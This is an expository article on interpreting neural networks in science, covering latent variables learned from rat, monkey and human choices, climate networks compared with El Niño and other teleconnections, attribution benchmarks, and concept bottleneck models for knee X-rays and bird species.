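Miller and colleagues compared their networks with a strong existing model of the same 20 rats, which researchers had built by hand with considerable effort. It combines a fast reward-seeking component, a slower one that repeats earlier choices (perseveration), and a very slow one that resembles the gambler's fallacy. The team trained each model on half of a rat's sessions, tested it on the other half, and scored it by the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the rat's actual choices.

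With β = 0.003, the disentangled networks fitted about as well as the hand-made model, and with β = 0.001 they did slightly better. At β = 0.001 they also matched an LSTM, a widely used recurrent network without these restrictions. The restrictions therefore reduced accuracy little, if at all, on this task.

It is less clear how many variables a rat has. For one example rat, the paper shows three networks:

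| β | Open latent variables | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | Mixes reward-seeking and repetition |
| 0.01 | 2 | Adds a slower variable that only tracks repetition |
| 0.003 | 3 | Adds a very slow variable that changes how the other two update |

Like the hand-made model, the third network has a fast, a slow and a very slow variable. In the hand-made model the very slow variable influences the choice directly, but in the network it changes the update rules of the other two. Both models predict about equally well, so we can't tell from the choices which arrangement is right. None of the three networks uses β = 0.001, the setting that gave the best predictions.

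Networks fitted to a second data set, from rats that compared the number of clicks on their left and right, learned variables that specialists would recognize. One network kept a running difference between the two counts, which slowly decayed back to zero. Another had an additional variable that dropped after each click and then recovered. While it was low, further clicks counted for less. Hand-made models of this task often include the same effect, called sensory adaptation.

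### One to four units

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, took the simpler approach of using very few units. They fitted a separate network to each animal or person across six reward-learning tasks and compared the networks with more than 30 hand-made models on the animal data and more than ten on the human data. Each unit is one variable that the network carries from trial to trial. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, while a typical hand-made model has 2 to 10. The network can therefore learn a much wider range of update rules.

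One to four units were enough to predict the choices of monkeys, rats and mice, and larger networks did not predict significantly better. In every animal task, a tiny network predicted better than any hand-made model with the same number of variables, though sometimes the margin was small. Predicting people's choices took 5 to 20 units. Their tasks were harder, with up to six actions or with rewards on a scale from 0 to 100, so species differences alone don't explain the higher number.

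The extra flexibility requires more data. The networks outperformed the hand-made models only after 500 to 3,000 trials per subject, but the human data sets had 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues therefore first trained a larger teacher network on all subjects, with each subject's identity as an additional input. They then trained a tiny network for each subject to reproduce the teacher's choice probabilities. For one mouse, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350. Because the teacher learns from all subjects, a habit common in the group could show up in the model of an individual who lacks it.

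A network with a single variable can be drawn completely. Ji-An and colleagues express its state as the logit

$$L = \ln\frac{P(A_1)}{P(A_2)}$$

which is 0 when the subject is indifferent between actions A₁ and A₂ and positive when it prefers A₁. A phase portrait plots the change in L after a trial against L before it, with one curve for each kind of trial. Where a curve crosses zero, that kind of trial leaves the preference unchanged. If the curve slopes gently downwards there, repeating the trial pulls the preference towards that point.

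A one-variable Q-learner makes a useful reference. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a strongest possible preference of L = 3 (a 95% chance of choosing A₁), its portrait consists of three straight lines:

| Trial | Change in L | Change if L = −1 | Preference after many repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ with reward | 0.3(3 − L) | +1.2 | 3 |
| Either action without reward | −0.3L | +0.3 | 0 |
| A₂ with reward | 0.3(−3 − L) | −0.6 | −3 |

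The slope gives the learning rate. An agent that uses Bayes' rule to infer which action is currently better has a different portrait. It treats a missing reward for A₁ like a reward for A₂, so no type of trial moves it back toward indifference. Its preference also shifts only slightly when an unexpected reward contradicts a firm belief, whereas the Q-learner's preference shifts most in that case.

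The portrait of a one-unit network fitted to a monkey looked more like Q-learning. Unrewarded trials led back to indifference, and unexpected rewards caused large changes. But the lines were curved, which means the learning rate varied with the strength of the monkey's preference, unlike in any of the hand-made models.

With two units, the phase portrait becomes a field of arrows. Ji-An and colleagues found that when a monkey's choice went unrewarded, the value of the chosen action drifted towards the value of the other action instead of towards zero. Suppose the chosen action is worth 0.2, the other is worth 0.8, and the drift rate is 0.3. After a failure, standard Q-learning lowers the chosen value to 0.14, whereas the new rule raises it to 0.2 + 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.38. Ji-An and colleagues added this rule to a hand-made model in which every term has a stated meaning. The model then predicted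 choices better than versions with ordinary forgetting and almost as well as the two-unit network, so the rule does more than describe that one network.

In another task, each action usually led to one of two places and occasionally to the other, and the reward depended on the place. A reward after an unusual transition is ambiguous because it could count in favour of either the action just taken or the one that normally leads to that place. After such rewards, the networks fitted to several rats and mice shifted towards indifference between the actions. None of the hand-made models showed this effect. Animals with a stronger effect tended to perform better (a correlation of 0.62).

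The number of units is only a rough estimate of how many variables the subject uses. Ji-An and colleagues warn that a network can miss a variable that changes very slowly or one with too little data. It can also need extra units to represent strongly nonlinear behaviour. Even a network with the right number of units can represent the wrong variables, as the two-unit networks for the actor-critic did.

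Someone still has to look at the portraits and put the rule into words, whereas several newer methods aim to produce the rule directly. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* starts from a fitted recurrent network and derives short equations from it. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, search through computer programs instead. On data from three species, the programs they found predicted choices better than the best hand-made models. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) describes a similar search that rewards programs for being short as well as accurate. Some predictions of those programs held up when the researchers reanalysed existing data.

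### Where one value per action is not enough

Q-learning uses the same values to store information about past rewards and to determine the next choice. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) tested whether such values are enough to explain human choices. They collected about 618,000 trials from 862 people who repeatedly chose among four options, whose rewards drifted over time between 1 and 100 points.

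The researchers began with the best hand-made model they could find, which keeps a value for each option and a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. They then replaced its parts with neural networks, removing one restriction at each step. They tested every version on people who were not in the training data, with chance accuracy at 25%.

| Model | What an update can use | Choices predicted correctly |
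|---|---|---|
| Best RL | The reward and the chosen option's value, in a hand-made formula | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | The same inputs, in a learned formula of any shape | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | The values of all four options as well | 65.4% |
| Memory-ANN | A separate learned memory of past rewards, and another of past actions | 68.3% |
| Ordinary recurrent network | Anything from the past | 68.3% |

The second row rules out explanations in which people follow some unusual but fixed formula for updating a value from its old level and the latest reward. RL-ANN could have learned such a formula, but it learned a nearly linear rule much like the hand-made one and hardly predicted better. Letting each update take all four options into account closed 4.6 points of the 7.5-point gap to the ordinary recurrent network, and the separate memories closed the remaining 2.9.

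People preferred options whose rewards had just risen, whereas a running average favors options whose rewards have just fallen. Suppose an option has a remembered value of 50 and the learning rate is 0.3. If the option gives 40 and then 60 points, its value ends at 50.9. If it gives 80 and then 60, its value ends at 59.3, so a person using a running average would be more likely to stay with it. Context-ANN and Memory-ANN reproduced people's preference for rising rewards, but RL-ANN did not. People also tried all four options in a row an average of 5.4 times per block. Memory-ANN came closest with 4.6, compared with 2.7 for RL-ANN.

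Memory-ANN can still be studied because its parts have fixed roles. It has separate memories for rewards and actions, and it adds their outputs to make a choice. Eckstein and colleagues broke the reward memory down into its main directions of variation. The strongest one controlled how sharply the model distinguished large rewards from small ones. It also correlated with people's response times, even though these were not in the training data. Other directions tracked either the last few rewards or the whole reward history.

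So the study rejects one particular bottleneck, a single running value per option that also drives the choice. It doesn't show that human memory in this task needs many variables, and the networks of Ji-An and colleagues did well with only 5 to 20 units on a similar four-option task. Eckstein and colleagues also fitted one model to everybody. They acknowledge that part of its advantage might come from picking up differences between people, though their additional analyses indicate that this doesn't explain the main result.

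Mice also seem to use more memory than simple learning rules allow. *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (2025) reports that rules in which each update depends only on the current trial miss part of how mice learn. Letting updates depend on several past trials was one of the changes that improved predictions on unseen data.

### What success on simulated agents proves

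A recovery test shows that a method can find the right variables when there are few of them, they fit the network's design and the data are plentiful. Failing the test would be a good reason to distrust a method, as with the two-unit networks and the actor-critic. Passing it is weaker evidence that the method will work on a real animal, which may meet none of those conditions. For example, the simulated Q-learner supplied 500,000 trials, compared with 15,500 in total from the two monkeys in the study by Ji-An and colleagues.

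The more serious problem is that a restricted network can produce a clean rule even when the subject doesn't follow it. For example, RL-ANN, when fitted to people's choices, learned a rule very close to textbook Q-learning, and anyone who looked only at its update curves might have concluded that people are Q-learners. An unrestricted recurrent network revealed the mistake by predicting 7.5 percentage points more of the choices. Any claim about recovered variables should therefore include such a comparison. The disentangled networks for rats pass this test at β = 0.001, but passing does not show which of several equally accurate models is right.

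Prior training can also put the expected answer into the network. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* describes a disentangled network trained first on simulated choices from a hand-made model and then on the choices of 41 people. Its latent variables matched the abstract structure of the task. This match is weaker evidence about the people than it would be if the network had learned only from their choices.

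Miller and colleagues accept that their method yields hypotheses about the brain and cannot confirm them. Brain measurements offer an independent check. Dopamine is a natural choice because many researchers think it signals the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. In *Simultaneous modeling of behavior and dopamine with disentangled RNNs*, Jain, Daw and colleagues (2025) trained a disentangled network on the choices of mice and froze it. They then trained a second head to predict dopamine responses from the network's latent variables and the current choice and reward. This head had a mean squared error of 1.66, compared with 2.22 for a baseline given only whether the mouse had received a reward and 1.67 for a hand-made model fitted to the dopamine data.

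The latent variables thus contain information about dopamine that the current reward does not. Jain and colleagues stress that the dopamine head used the same latent variables as the choice head. This adds little, since nothing in the first stage of training encouraged the network to store useful information in the others. The network was slightly worse than a hand-made model at predicting choices, scoring 0.602 against 0.617.

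Miller and colleagues suggest a more direct test: intervening on both the model and the animal. A researcher would set one latent variable to zero on some trials and record how the predicted choices change, then silence the corresponding neurons in an animal to see whether its choices change in the same way.

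## Climate: comparing learned variables and attributions with El Niño and other known patterns

Nobody can run experiments on the real climate, but scientists can compare a network with large-scale climate patterns known from decades of research. The best known is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every two to seven years. El Niño and its cool counterpart, La Niña, also change the clouds above the ocean and the heat stored below its surface.

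The Oceanic Niño Index tracks El Niño by averaging how far sea-surface temperatures depart from normal over three months in the region between 170° and 120° west and within 5° of the equator. An index of +0.5 °C or more for five consecutive months counts as El Niño, and −0.5 °C or less for five consecutive months counts as La Niña. Because it is an average over the whole region, the index doesn't show where the anomaly is strongest, which varies from the central Pacific to the coast of South America.

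El Niño also affects weather far away, such as temperatures in Seattle and rainfall in East Africa. When the weather in one region depends on the ocean in another, the link is called a teleconnection.

### Convection through five numbers

Convection, the rising of warm, moist air, produces many of the world's clouds and much of its rain. It takes place over a few kilometres, but the grid cells of a global climate model are usually about 100 kilometres wide, so the model needs an approximate rule for convection's effects. In *Non-Linear Dimensionality Reduction with a Variational Encoder Decoder to Understand Convective Processes*, Behrens, Beucler and colleagues (2022) trained a network to serve as this rule. Their data came from a simulated planet covered by ocean, where a small high-resolution model inside each grid cell computed the convection.

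The input is 64 numbers that describe the air in a grid cell, mostly its temperature and humidity at 30 heights. The encoder compresses them into five latent variables, with the same kind of penalty as in SciNet. The head uses these variables to predict 65 quantities, including rainfall and the rate of heating at each height, and to reconstruct the 64 inputs.

Behrens and colleagues chose five latent variables as a compromise between accuracy and interpretability. With five, the mean squared error was 0.165, compared with 0.135 for a much larger network without a bottleneck and 0.243 for a linear network with five latent variables. Even two variables gave a lower error than a linear network without a bottleneck. Using eight instead of five lowered the error by only about 0.012, which brought it close to that of the large network. But with six or more, either one variable lost influence or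 several affected the same quantities, which made them harder to interpret.

To find out what a variable represents, the researchers set all five variables to their medians, then moved that one to its 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles. At each step, the head produced a complete description of the air and its convection, which the researchers compared with known weather regimes.

| Variable | Low values | High values |
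|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polar air, about 0 °C at the surface | Tropical air, about 25 °C at the surface |
| 2 | Cold, stable daytime air in the southern mid-latitudes | Warm, moist night-time air in the subtropics |
| 3 | Moist night-time air that is drying near the surface | Dry daytime air that shallow convection is moistening |
| 4 | High, thin clouds without rain, as near a warm front | Lower, thicker clouds with moderate rain, as near a cold front |
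| 5 | Deep convection with heavy rain | Stable, dry air without rain |

The label for the low end of variable 5, for example, is based on several signs. The air heats up through almost its full depth, little infrared radiation escapes to space because the cloud tops are high and cold, and rain falls at up to 0.6 millimetres per hour. The heating profile also resembles one from earlier work on tropical convection. Only a meteorologist could have explained the variable in these terms.

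Prediction error alone would not have led to these variables. A version without the penalty had the same error, 0.165, but changing its latent variables one at a time revealed neither the thick rain clouds nor deep convection.

The method also assumes that one variable can change while the others stay fixed. Variables 2 and 5 have a correlation of −0.74, which Behrens and colleagues consider physically reasonable because deep convection needs warm, moist air. Changing only one of them can therefore create combinations that are rare in the simulation, where the head's output is less trustworthy.

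The head reconstructs its inputs because an earlier version, which predicted only convection, was harder to interpret. That version's latent space mainly sorted the air by how strongly convection heated or moistened it, and it placed air from the two poles close together. Requiring reconstruction made the bottleneck keep information about the surrounding climate, so the researchers could see the conditions in which each kind of convection occurs.

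As a result, the bottleneck now also holds information that the prediction does not need. Variables 1 and 2 mostly describe the large-scale climate, and Behrens and colleagues say that variable 1 is not necessarily linked to convection. They conclude that the relevant information has closer to five dimensions than 64. This is a plausible rough estimate, but the network does not show that convection depends on exactly five quantities.

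### Twenty variables for the tropical Pacific

Wisinski, Molina and colleagues (2026) looked for El Niño in a bottleneck in *Exploring coupled tropical Pacific variability within a Multi-branch β-Variational Autoencoder*. Satellites have observed only about 14 El Niños and 14 La Niñas, too few to train such a network, so the researchers used 500 years of simulated climate. For each of the 6,000 months, the network received maps of sea-surface temperature, heat in the top 700 metres of the ocean and outgoing infrared radiation, which is low over tall clouds. It then reconstructed all three maps from 20 latent variables.

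The researchers correlated each variable with the El Niño index, first in the same month and then with shifts of up to two years in either direction. The sign of a latent variable is arbitrary, so a strong negative correlation is as good a match as a strong positive one.

| Variable | Correlation in the same month | Strongest correlation | Main content, as the researchers read it |
|---|---|---|---|
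| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82, same month | Eastern Pacific El Niño, in both ocean and atmosphere |
| 17 | −0.81 | −0.83, 1 month before the index | Mostly atmospheric |
| 20 | −0.72 | −0.72, same month | Sea surface and atmosphere |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.74, 4 months after the index | Coastal warming and heat below the surface |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.40, 5 months before the index | Mostly atmospheric |
| 9 | −0.05 | 0.42, 6 months after the index | Mostly below the surface |

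Variables 1, 17 and 20 clearly match the El Niño index. Variable 2 seems to follow El Niño with a delay, which the same-month correlation largely misses. The weaker shifted correlations deserve more caution, because picking the strongest of 49 possible shifts inflates every correlation. Variables 5, 9 and 13 had the weakest same-month correlations. Six other variables varied most strongly over periods of ten years or more, much longer than the usual El Niño cycle, and several of these correlated with known decadal patterns in the Pacific.

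A correlation with the index doesn't show what a variable does in the model. Wisinski and colleagues therefore moved one variable from −3 to +3, held the other 19 at zero and decoded the results. At each point on the map, they fitted a line to the decoded values. The line's slope shows how strongly that point responds to the variable.

Variables 1, 6 and 12 mainly warmed or cooled the eastern Pacific, while 15, 19 and 20 acted most strongly in the central Pacific. These two groups correspond to the two known types of El Niño. Seven variables warmed some areas and cooled others, which made them difficult to interpret. One of these was variable 17, despite its correlation of −0.81 with an index based entirely on sea-surface temperature. Its largest effect was on outgoing radiation. It probably follows the index because it mainly describes clouds, which shift during El Niño.

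Estimates of a variable's importance depended on the values at which the other variables were held. Variable 1 alone generated nearly 70% as much variance in sea-surface temperature as the full model when the others were set to zero, but only about 20% when they were set to their averages. Wisinski and colleagues suspect that setting the others to zero pushes the head away from the states it was trained on. Their slope maps also set the others to zero, but they report that using the averages gave broadly similar maps.

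### Separating the effects of two oceans

East Africa usually gets more rain from October to December during El Niño. It also gets more rain when the western Indian Ocean is unusually warm and the eastern part unusually cool, which is one phase of a pattern called the Indian Ocean Dipole. El Niño can contribute to this phase, so a correlation between El Niño and rainfall cannot show whether the Pacific has any direct effect.

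The question has practical consequences. In 2015, humanitarian organizations in Somalia and Kenya prepared for floods because past strong El Niños had brought heavy rain. The rains were weaker than forecast, partly because Indian Ocean temperature anomalies were also weaker than forecast.

Spuler, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Regional Impacts of Joint Teleconnections Using Causal Representation Learning*, built a model called DAG-VAE to separate the two routes. It compresses Pacific temperatures into one number, P, Indian Ocean temperatures into another, I, and East African rainfall into two, R. Leaving out the noise, these are related by

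$$I = aP, \qquad R = bP + cI$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives R = (b + ac)P. The direct effect of the Pacific is b, and the effect through the Indian Ocean is ac. To isolate b, the researchers set I to normal conditions and vary P. The model learns the coefficients, but the researchers chose the directions of influence from physical knowledge. The estimates could be wrong if another important cause of rainfall were linked to both oceans.

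The model was first trained on hindcasts, which are retrospective forecasts that provide many simulated versions of each season from 1981 to 2023. It was then trained further on a reanalysis, a reconstruction of the actual weather from observations and a weather model.

The comparison methods summarize the climate data and predict rainfall in separate steps. One uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sums of a map's values that capture the most variation, then predicts rainfall from these sums with a regression. The other two start from the standard indices for El Niño and the Indian Ocean Dipole. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual rainfall anomalies in seasons held back for testing.

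| Method | Hindcasts | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| DAG-VAE | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Principal components and regression | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Indices, predicting average rainfall in the region | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Indices, predicting rainfall at each point | 0.48 | 0.21 |

Spuler and colleagues credit DAG-VAE's advantage to learning the ocean patterns and their effects together. But DAG-VAE, unlike the other methods, can also learn nonlinear patterns, so the comparison can't separate these two causes. All the correlations are low on the reanalysis.

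In the hindcasts, the Indian Ocean alone made the whole region wetter or drier. El Niño's direct effect was weaker, with more rain off the coast and less inland. These two changes tend to cancel, so averaging rainfall over the region largely hides the effect.

### Relevance maps and the El Niño region

Most climate networks have no bottleneck designed for people to read, so researchers usually ask which parts of the input influenced a forecast. *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences* (Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2019) introduced many climate scientists to relevance maps, which highlight those parts. *Identifying Opportunities for Skillful Weather Prediction with Interpretable Neural Networks* (Barnes, Toms and colleagues, 2020) adapted an example from that paper, using a small network to predict from a global map of sea-surface temperatures whether Seattle would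 be warmer or colder than normal three months later.

The network was right 62% of the time on test data. Accuracy rose to 82% for the most confident tenth of its predictions, although that is only about 17 forecasts. Barnes and colleagues then used layer-wise relevance propagation to map which parts of the ocean had contributed to its predictions. They averaged the maps for 63 confident, correct predictions from the training and test data, and the El Niño region stood out. This fits what meteorologists already knew about El Niño's influence on mid-latitude temperatures.

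This kind of agreement is weak evidence. The researchers knew where to look and judged the match by eye, without a score or an estimate of how often an unrelated map would look equally convincing. Temperatures at neighbouring points in the ocean also rise and fall together, so a network could use one part of the El Niño region as a stand-in for another, or for something that varies with it.

The method may also give the expected region higher scores, because relevance propagation often amounts to gradient times input. If the gradient is 0.1 everywhere, a temperature 2 °C above normal in the eastern Pacific scores 0.2, while one 0.4 °C above normal elsewhere scores 0.04, even though the network responds equally to a degree of warming in either place. El Niño produces some of the largest temperature anomalies in the tropical Pacific, so its region could stand out for this reason alone.

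Barnes and colleagues say that the maps don't establish causation and treat them as a starting point for physical research. Researchers still use visual comparison. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Bevlich and Craig, 2026) compares maps to link directions in the internal activity of the weather model GraphCast to humidity and large atmospheric waves, and describes these links as preliminary.

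### Data with a known correct attribution

A stricter test uses artificial data for which the correct attribution is known. *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience* (Mamalakis and colleagues, 2021) introduces such a benchmark for climate research. The target is a sum of functions, one for each input, so each input's contribution is the value of its function. A researcher can train a network on these data and compare the attributions for the network with the known contributions.

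For example, let the target be x₁² + 3x₂, and take the point x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2. A network that has learned the function perfectly would get these scores:

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Known contribution | 1 | 6 |
| Gradient | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | 1 | 6 |

Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the distance from the baseline. It is exact here because the baseline is zero. If the baseline for x₁ were 1, x₁ would score 0. The gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change, so it is not wrong when it differs from the contribution.

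These benchmarks test the network and the attribution method together, so a good method can look bad if the network has learned something other than the intended relationship. To limit this problem, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), which applies the idea to image networks, uses a network with slightly over 99% test accuracy. It argues that any remaining disagreement should come mostly from the attribution methods. *XAI-Units* (2025) is less confident that attributions derived from the data will hold for a trained network, and favours testing methods on hand-built models whose behaviour is known. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that artificial data can only partly validate a method because they cannot cover every feature of real problems.

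A sum of separate functions also leaves out the interactions that make climate difficult to predict. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, therefore used the Lorenz system, a chaotic model that began as a simplified description of convection:

$$\dot{x} = 10(y - x), \qquad \dot{y} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \dot{z} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

Higgs and colleagues trained a network that predicted all three variables 0.25 time units ahead almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). The equations determine how a small change in the starting state affects the later state, so they could calculate a reference without using the network. They calculated a separate version for each of three families of attribution methods: plain gradients, methods that weight the gradient by the input, and methods that measure change from a chosen baseline.

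They did not find a single best method. Each family grouped with the reference built for it, while different families could disagree almost completely:

| Comparison | Correlation with signs | Correlation of sizes only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input and two common rules for relevance propagation | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Gradient times input and a rule that keeps only positive contributions | 0.68 | 0.50 |
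| Plain gradients and input-weighted methods | −0.08 to 0.02 | up to 0.35 |

The two families of methods measure different things, so the near-zero correlations don't mean that either is wrong. Ranking methods is useful only when they measure the same thing. The middle row shows that the choice of rule matters even within a family. A map that ignores signs can make methods look more similar than they are.

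The network's explanations could be furthest from the physical references where its forecasts were best. This weakens the argument that high accuracy makes a benchmark fair. A function can have nearly correct values but incorrect slopes. For instance, adding 0.001 sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 1.

### What a match or a mismatch can mean

A match with a known pattern can confirm what the model has learned if the pattern is specific enough that the comparison could have failed. For example, in 2021 MacLeod and colleagues studied East African rainfall by replacing sea-surface temperatures in one ocean at a time in a slightly older version of the forecasting model that produced the hindcasts. They found that the Indian Ocean changed rainfall across the whole region, while the Pacific produced a contrast between coast and inland. DAG-VAE recovered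 both patterns without training on those experiments. This is much better evidence than a highlighted El Niño region, but it concerns the behaviour of the forecasting model, not necessarily the real climate.

A mismatch can expose an error if the reference is more reliable than the network. In the Lorenz system, the equations are exact, and a plain gradient gives the network's exact slope. If that slope differs from the one given by the equations, the network has learned the wrong slope, even if its forecast is accurate. In real climate research, the reference usually comes from another model or from limited observations, so it may also be wrong.

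Wisinski and colleagues could not link several of their latent variables to known Pacific patterns. They suggest that the network may have failed to extract anything meaningful, or that these variables may reflect processes nobody has recognized yet.

Wisinski and colleagues retrained the network 50 times from different random starting points to see whether the same variables returned. The reconstruction errors hardly changed, but even after the variables were matched as well as possible, their average correlation with the originals was only about 0.5. Variable 1, the clearest match with El Niño, reached just 0.65. The data and training objective evidently do not determine these variables well. An unexplained variable that appears in only some runs is a poor candidate for a new climate process.

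DAG-VAE passes this test more easily, with average correlations between runs of at least 0.81 for every latent variable. This may be partly because it has only one variable per ocean, which can't mix with a second. Its result for the reanalysis is therefore a more serious candidate for a discovery. In that result, the direct effect of the Pacific no longer had opposite signs on the coast and inland. La Niña made the whole region drier, and El Niño brought slightly more rain to inland areas.

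Spuler and colleagues offer two explanations. The forecasting model may be biased, since its Indian Ocean seems to react too strongly to the Pacific, or the reanalysis may contain too few seasons. The new pattern persisted when they changed the training period, including when they extended it back to 1940, which makes a chance result less likely. But the training periods overlap, and the reanalysis has known errors in rainfall over the region. Observational records of the Indian Ocean also differ substantially even after 1990, so repeating the analysis with another record would be a useful next test.

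## Bird species and knee X-rays: predicting through named concepts

The climate researchers had to work out after training what their latent variables meant, and in one of their networks the variables changed considerably from run to run. Labeling every training example with the true value of each concept prevents both problems, because the encoder can learn to predict those values and each unit of the bottleneck has a name from the start. A concept bottleneck model predicts the named concepts first and then predicts the target from them alone.

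Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Earlier versions for recognizing faces and animals date from 2009, but networks that predict directly from pixels soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues wanted to match the accuracy of those networks while letting a radiologist ask, for example, whether the model would still predict severe arthritis if there were no bone spur.

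The first of their two datasets contains 36,369 knee X-ray observations from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The target is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, radiologists' standard measure of severity, which here runs from 0 to 3. The ten concepts describe bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space on the inner and outer sides of the knee. Radiologists use such findings to assign the grade, so the field already accepts explanations in these terms.

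The other dataset has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For each photograph, one crowd worker without special training marked which of 312 attributes the bird had. The answers were inconsistent, since one worker might call a belly red and another reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore gave all photographs of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. If workers had marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph got that label, even if the wings were hidden. The researchers then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote.

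### Three ways to train

Let f be the encoder, g the head, and c the true concepts for an input x with target y. The loss L_C measures the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the target. Independent training fits the two parts separately, and the head sees only true concepts:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_C(f(x_i), c_i), \qquad \hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_Y(g(c_i), y_i)$$

Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, then trains the head on the encoder's output:

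$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_i L_Y(g(\hat f(x_i)), y_i)$$

Joint training fits both parts at once:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \left[ L_Y(g(f(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda L_C(f(x_i), c_i) \right]$$

An independently trained head is well suited to corrected concepts, but in use it usually receives the encoder's imperfect scores. A sequentially trained head can adapt to their errors, for example by relying less on a concept that the encoder often gets wrong. Joint training also lets the encoder adjust the concepts to improve the final prediction, which may make them match their names less closely. The setting λ controls how much the encoder can adjust them. As λ approaches zero, the jointly trained model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows, it approaches the sequential model. Koh and colleagues used λ = 1 for the knees and λ = 0.01 for the birds.

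### What the bottleneck costs

The table gives test errors. Knee errors are root mean square errors, in grades for the target and in standard deviations for the concepts. The ordinary network has no concept units, so its concept errors come from linear probes trained to predict the concepts from its internal activity.

| Training | Knee grade | Knee concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts | Species, changed backgrounds |
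|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% | 62.7% |

On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. On bird species, the bottleneck added 2.4 percentage points of error with joint training and more than six with the other two methods.

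Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the good result on knees, based on a simplified case in which all relationships are linear. Suppose the input has d dimensions, there are k concepts, and the noise in the concepts and the target has variance σ_C² and σ_Y². With enough training examples, the avoidable errors of the independent model and the ordinary one satisfy

$$\frac{\text{avoidable error with bottleneck}}{\text{avoidable error without}} \le 1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right) \cdot \frac{\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}$$

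For ten concepts, 1,000 input dimensions, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the bound is 0.1. A bottleneck therefore helps most when there are few concepts and their labels are less noisy than the target.

The last column of the table comes from an experiment on misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. During training, each species appeared against its own kind of background, such as a forest path. For the test, they shuffled the backgrounds, so a cuckoo from the forest path might appear in a coffee shop. The ordinary network had learned to use the background and got the species wrong 62.7% of the time. The concept models did better because species share concepts, so a concept such as black wings appeared against many backgrounds in training. But they still got the species wrong about half the time, and their concept error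 rate was around 7%, twice the rate on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to give the same protection.

### One prediction, step by step

For *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) built a bird model small enough to follow by hand. It distinguishes Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow using six concepts and a linear head. The head adds up the weights of the detected concepts to get a total s and converts it into a probability:

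$$s = \sum_j w_j c_j, \qquad P(\text{Savannah}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Here is a prediction for one photograph, with weights invented for illustration. Positive weights favour the Savannah sparrow.

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Warm-coloured chest | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Plain sides | 1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Crested head | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
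| White throat | 1 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Striped chest | 0 | +2.5 | 0 |
| Total | | | −0.5 |

The model assigns a 38% probability to Savannah sparrow, so it predicts Le Conte's. In words, the explanation would be "This is probably Le Conte's sparrow, because its warm-coloured eyebrow and plain sides together outweigh its white throat."

That sentence is accurate but leaves out the most important fact, that the encoder did not detect a striped chest. If it had, the total would have been 2.0 and the probability of a Savannah sparrow 88%. The missing stripes decide the prediction but contribute zero to the total. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, identifies this as a common weakness. A zero can mean that the evidence for a concept is weak, that the concept is definitely absent, or that nobody can tell, perhaps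 because the chest is out of view.

### Correcting a concept

Suppose a birdwatcher sees stripes on the chest in the photograph. If the score for chest stripes is changed from 0 to 1, the head recomputes the total and the prediction switches to the Savannah sparrow without retraining. This intervention on the model shows what it would predict with a different score, but doesn't establish cause and effect in nature. For example, Koh and colleagues note that swelling could help a model predict arthritis even if it doesn't cause the disease.

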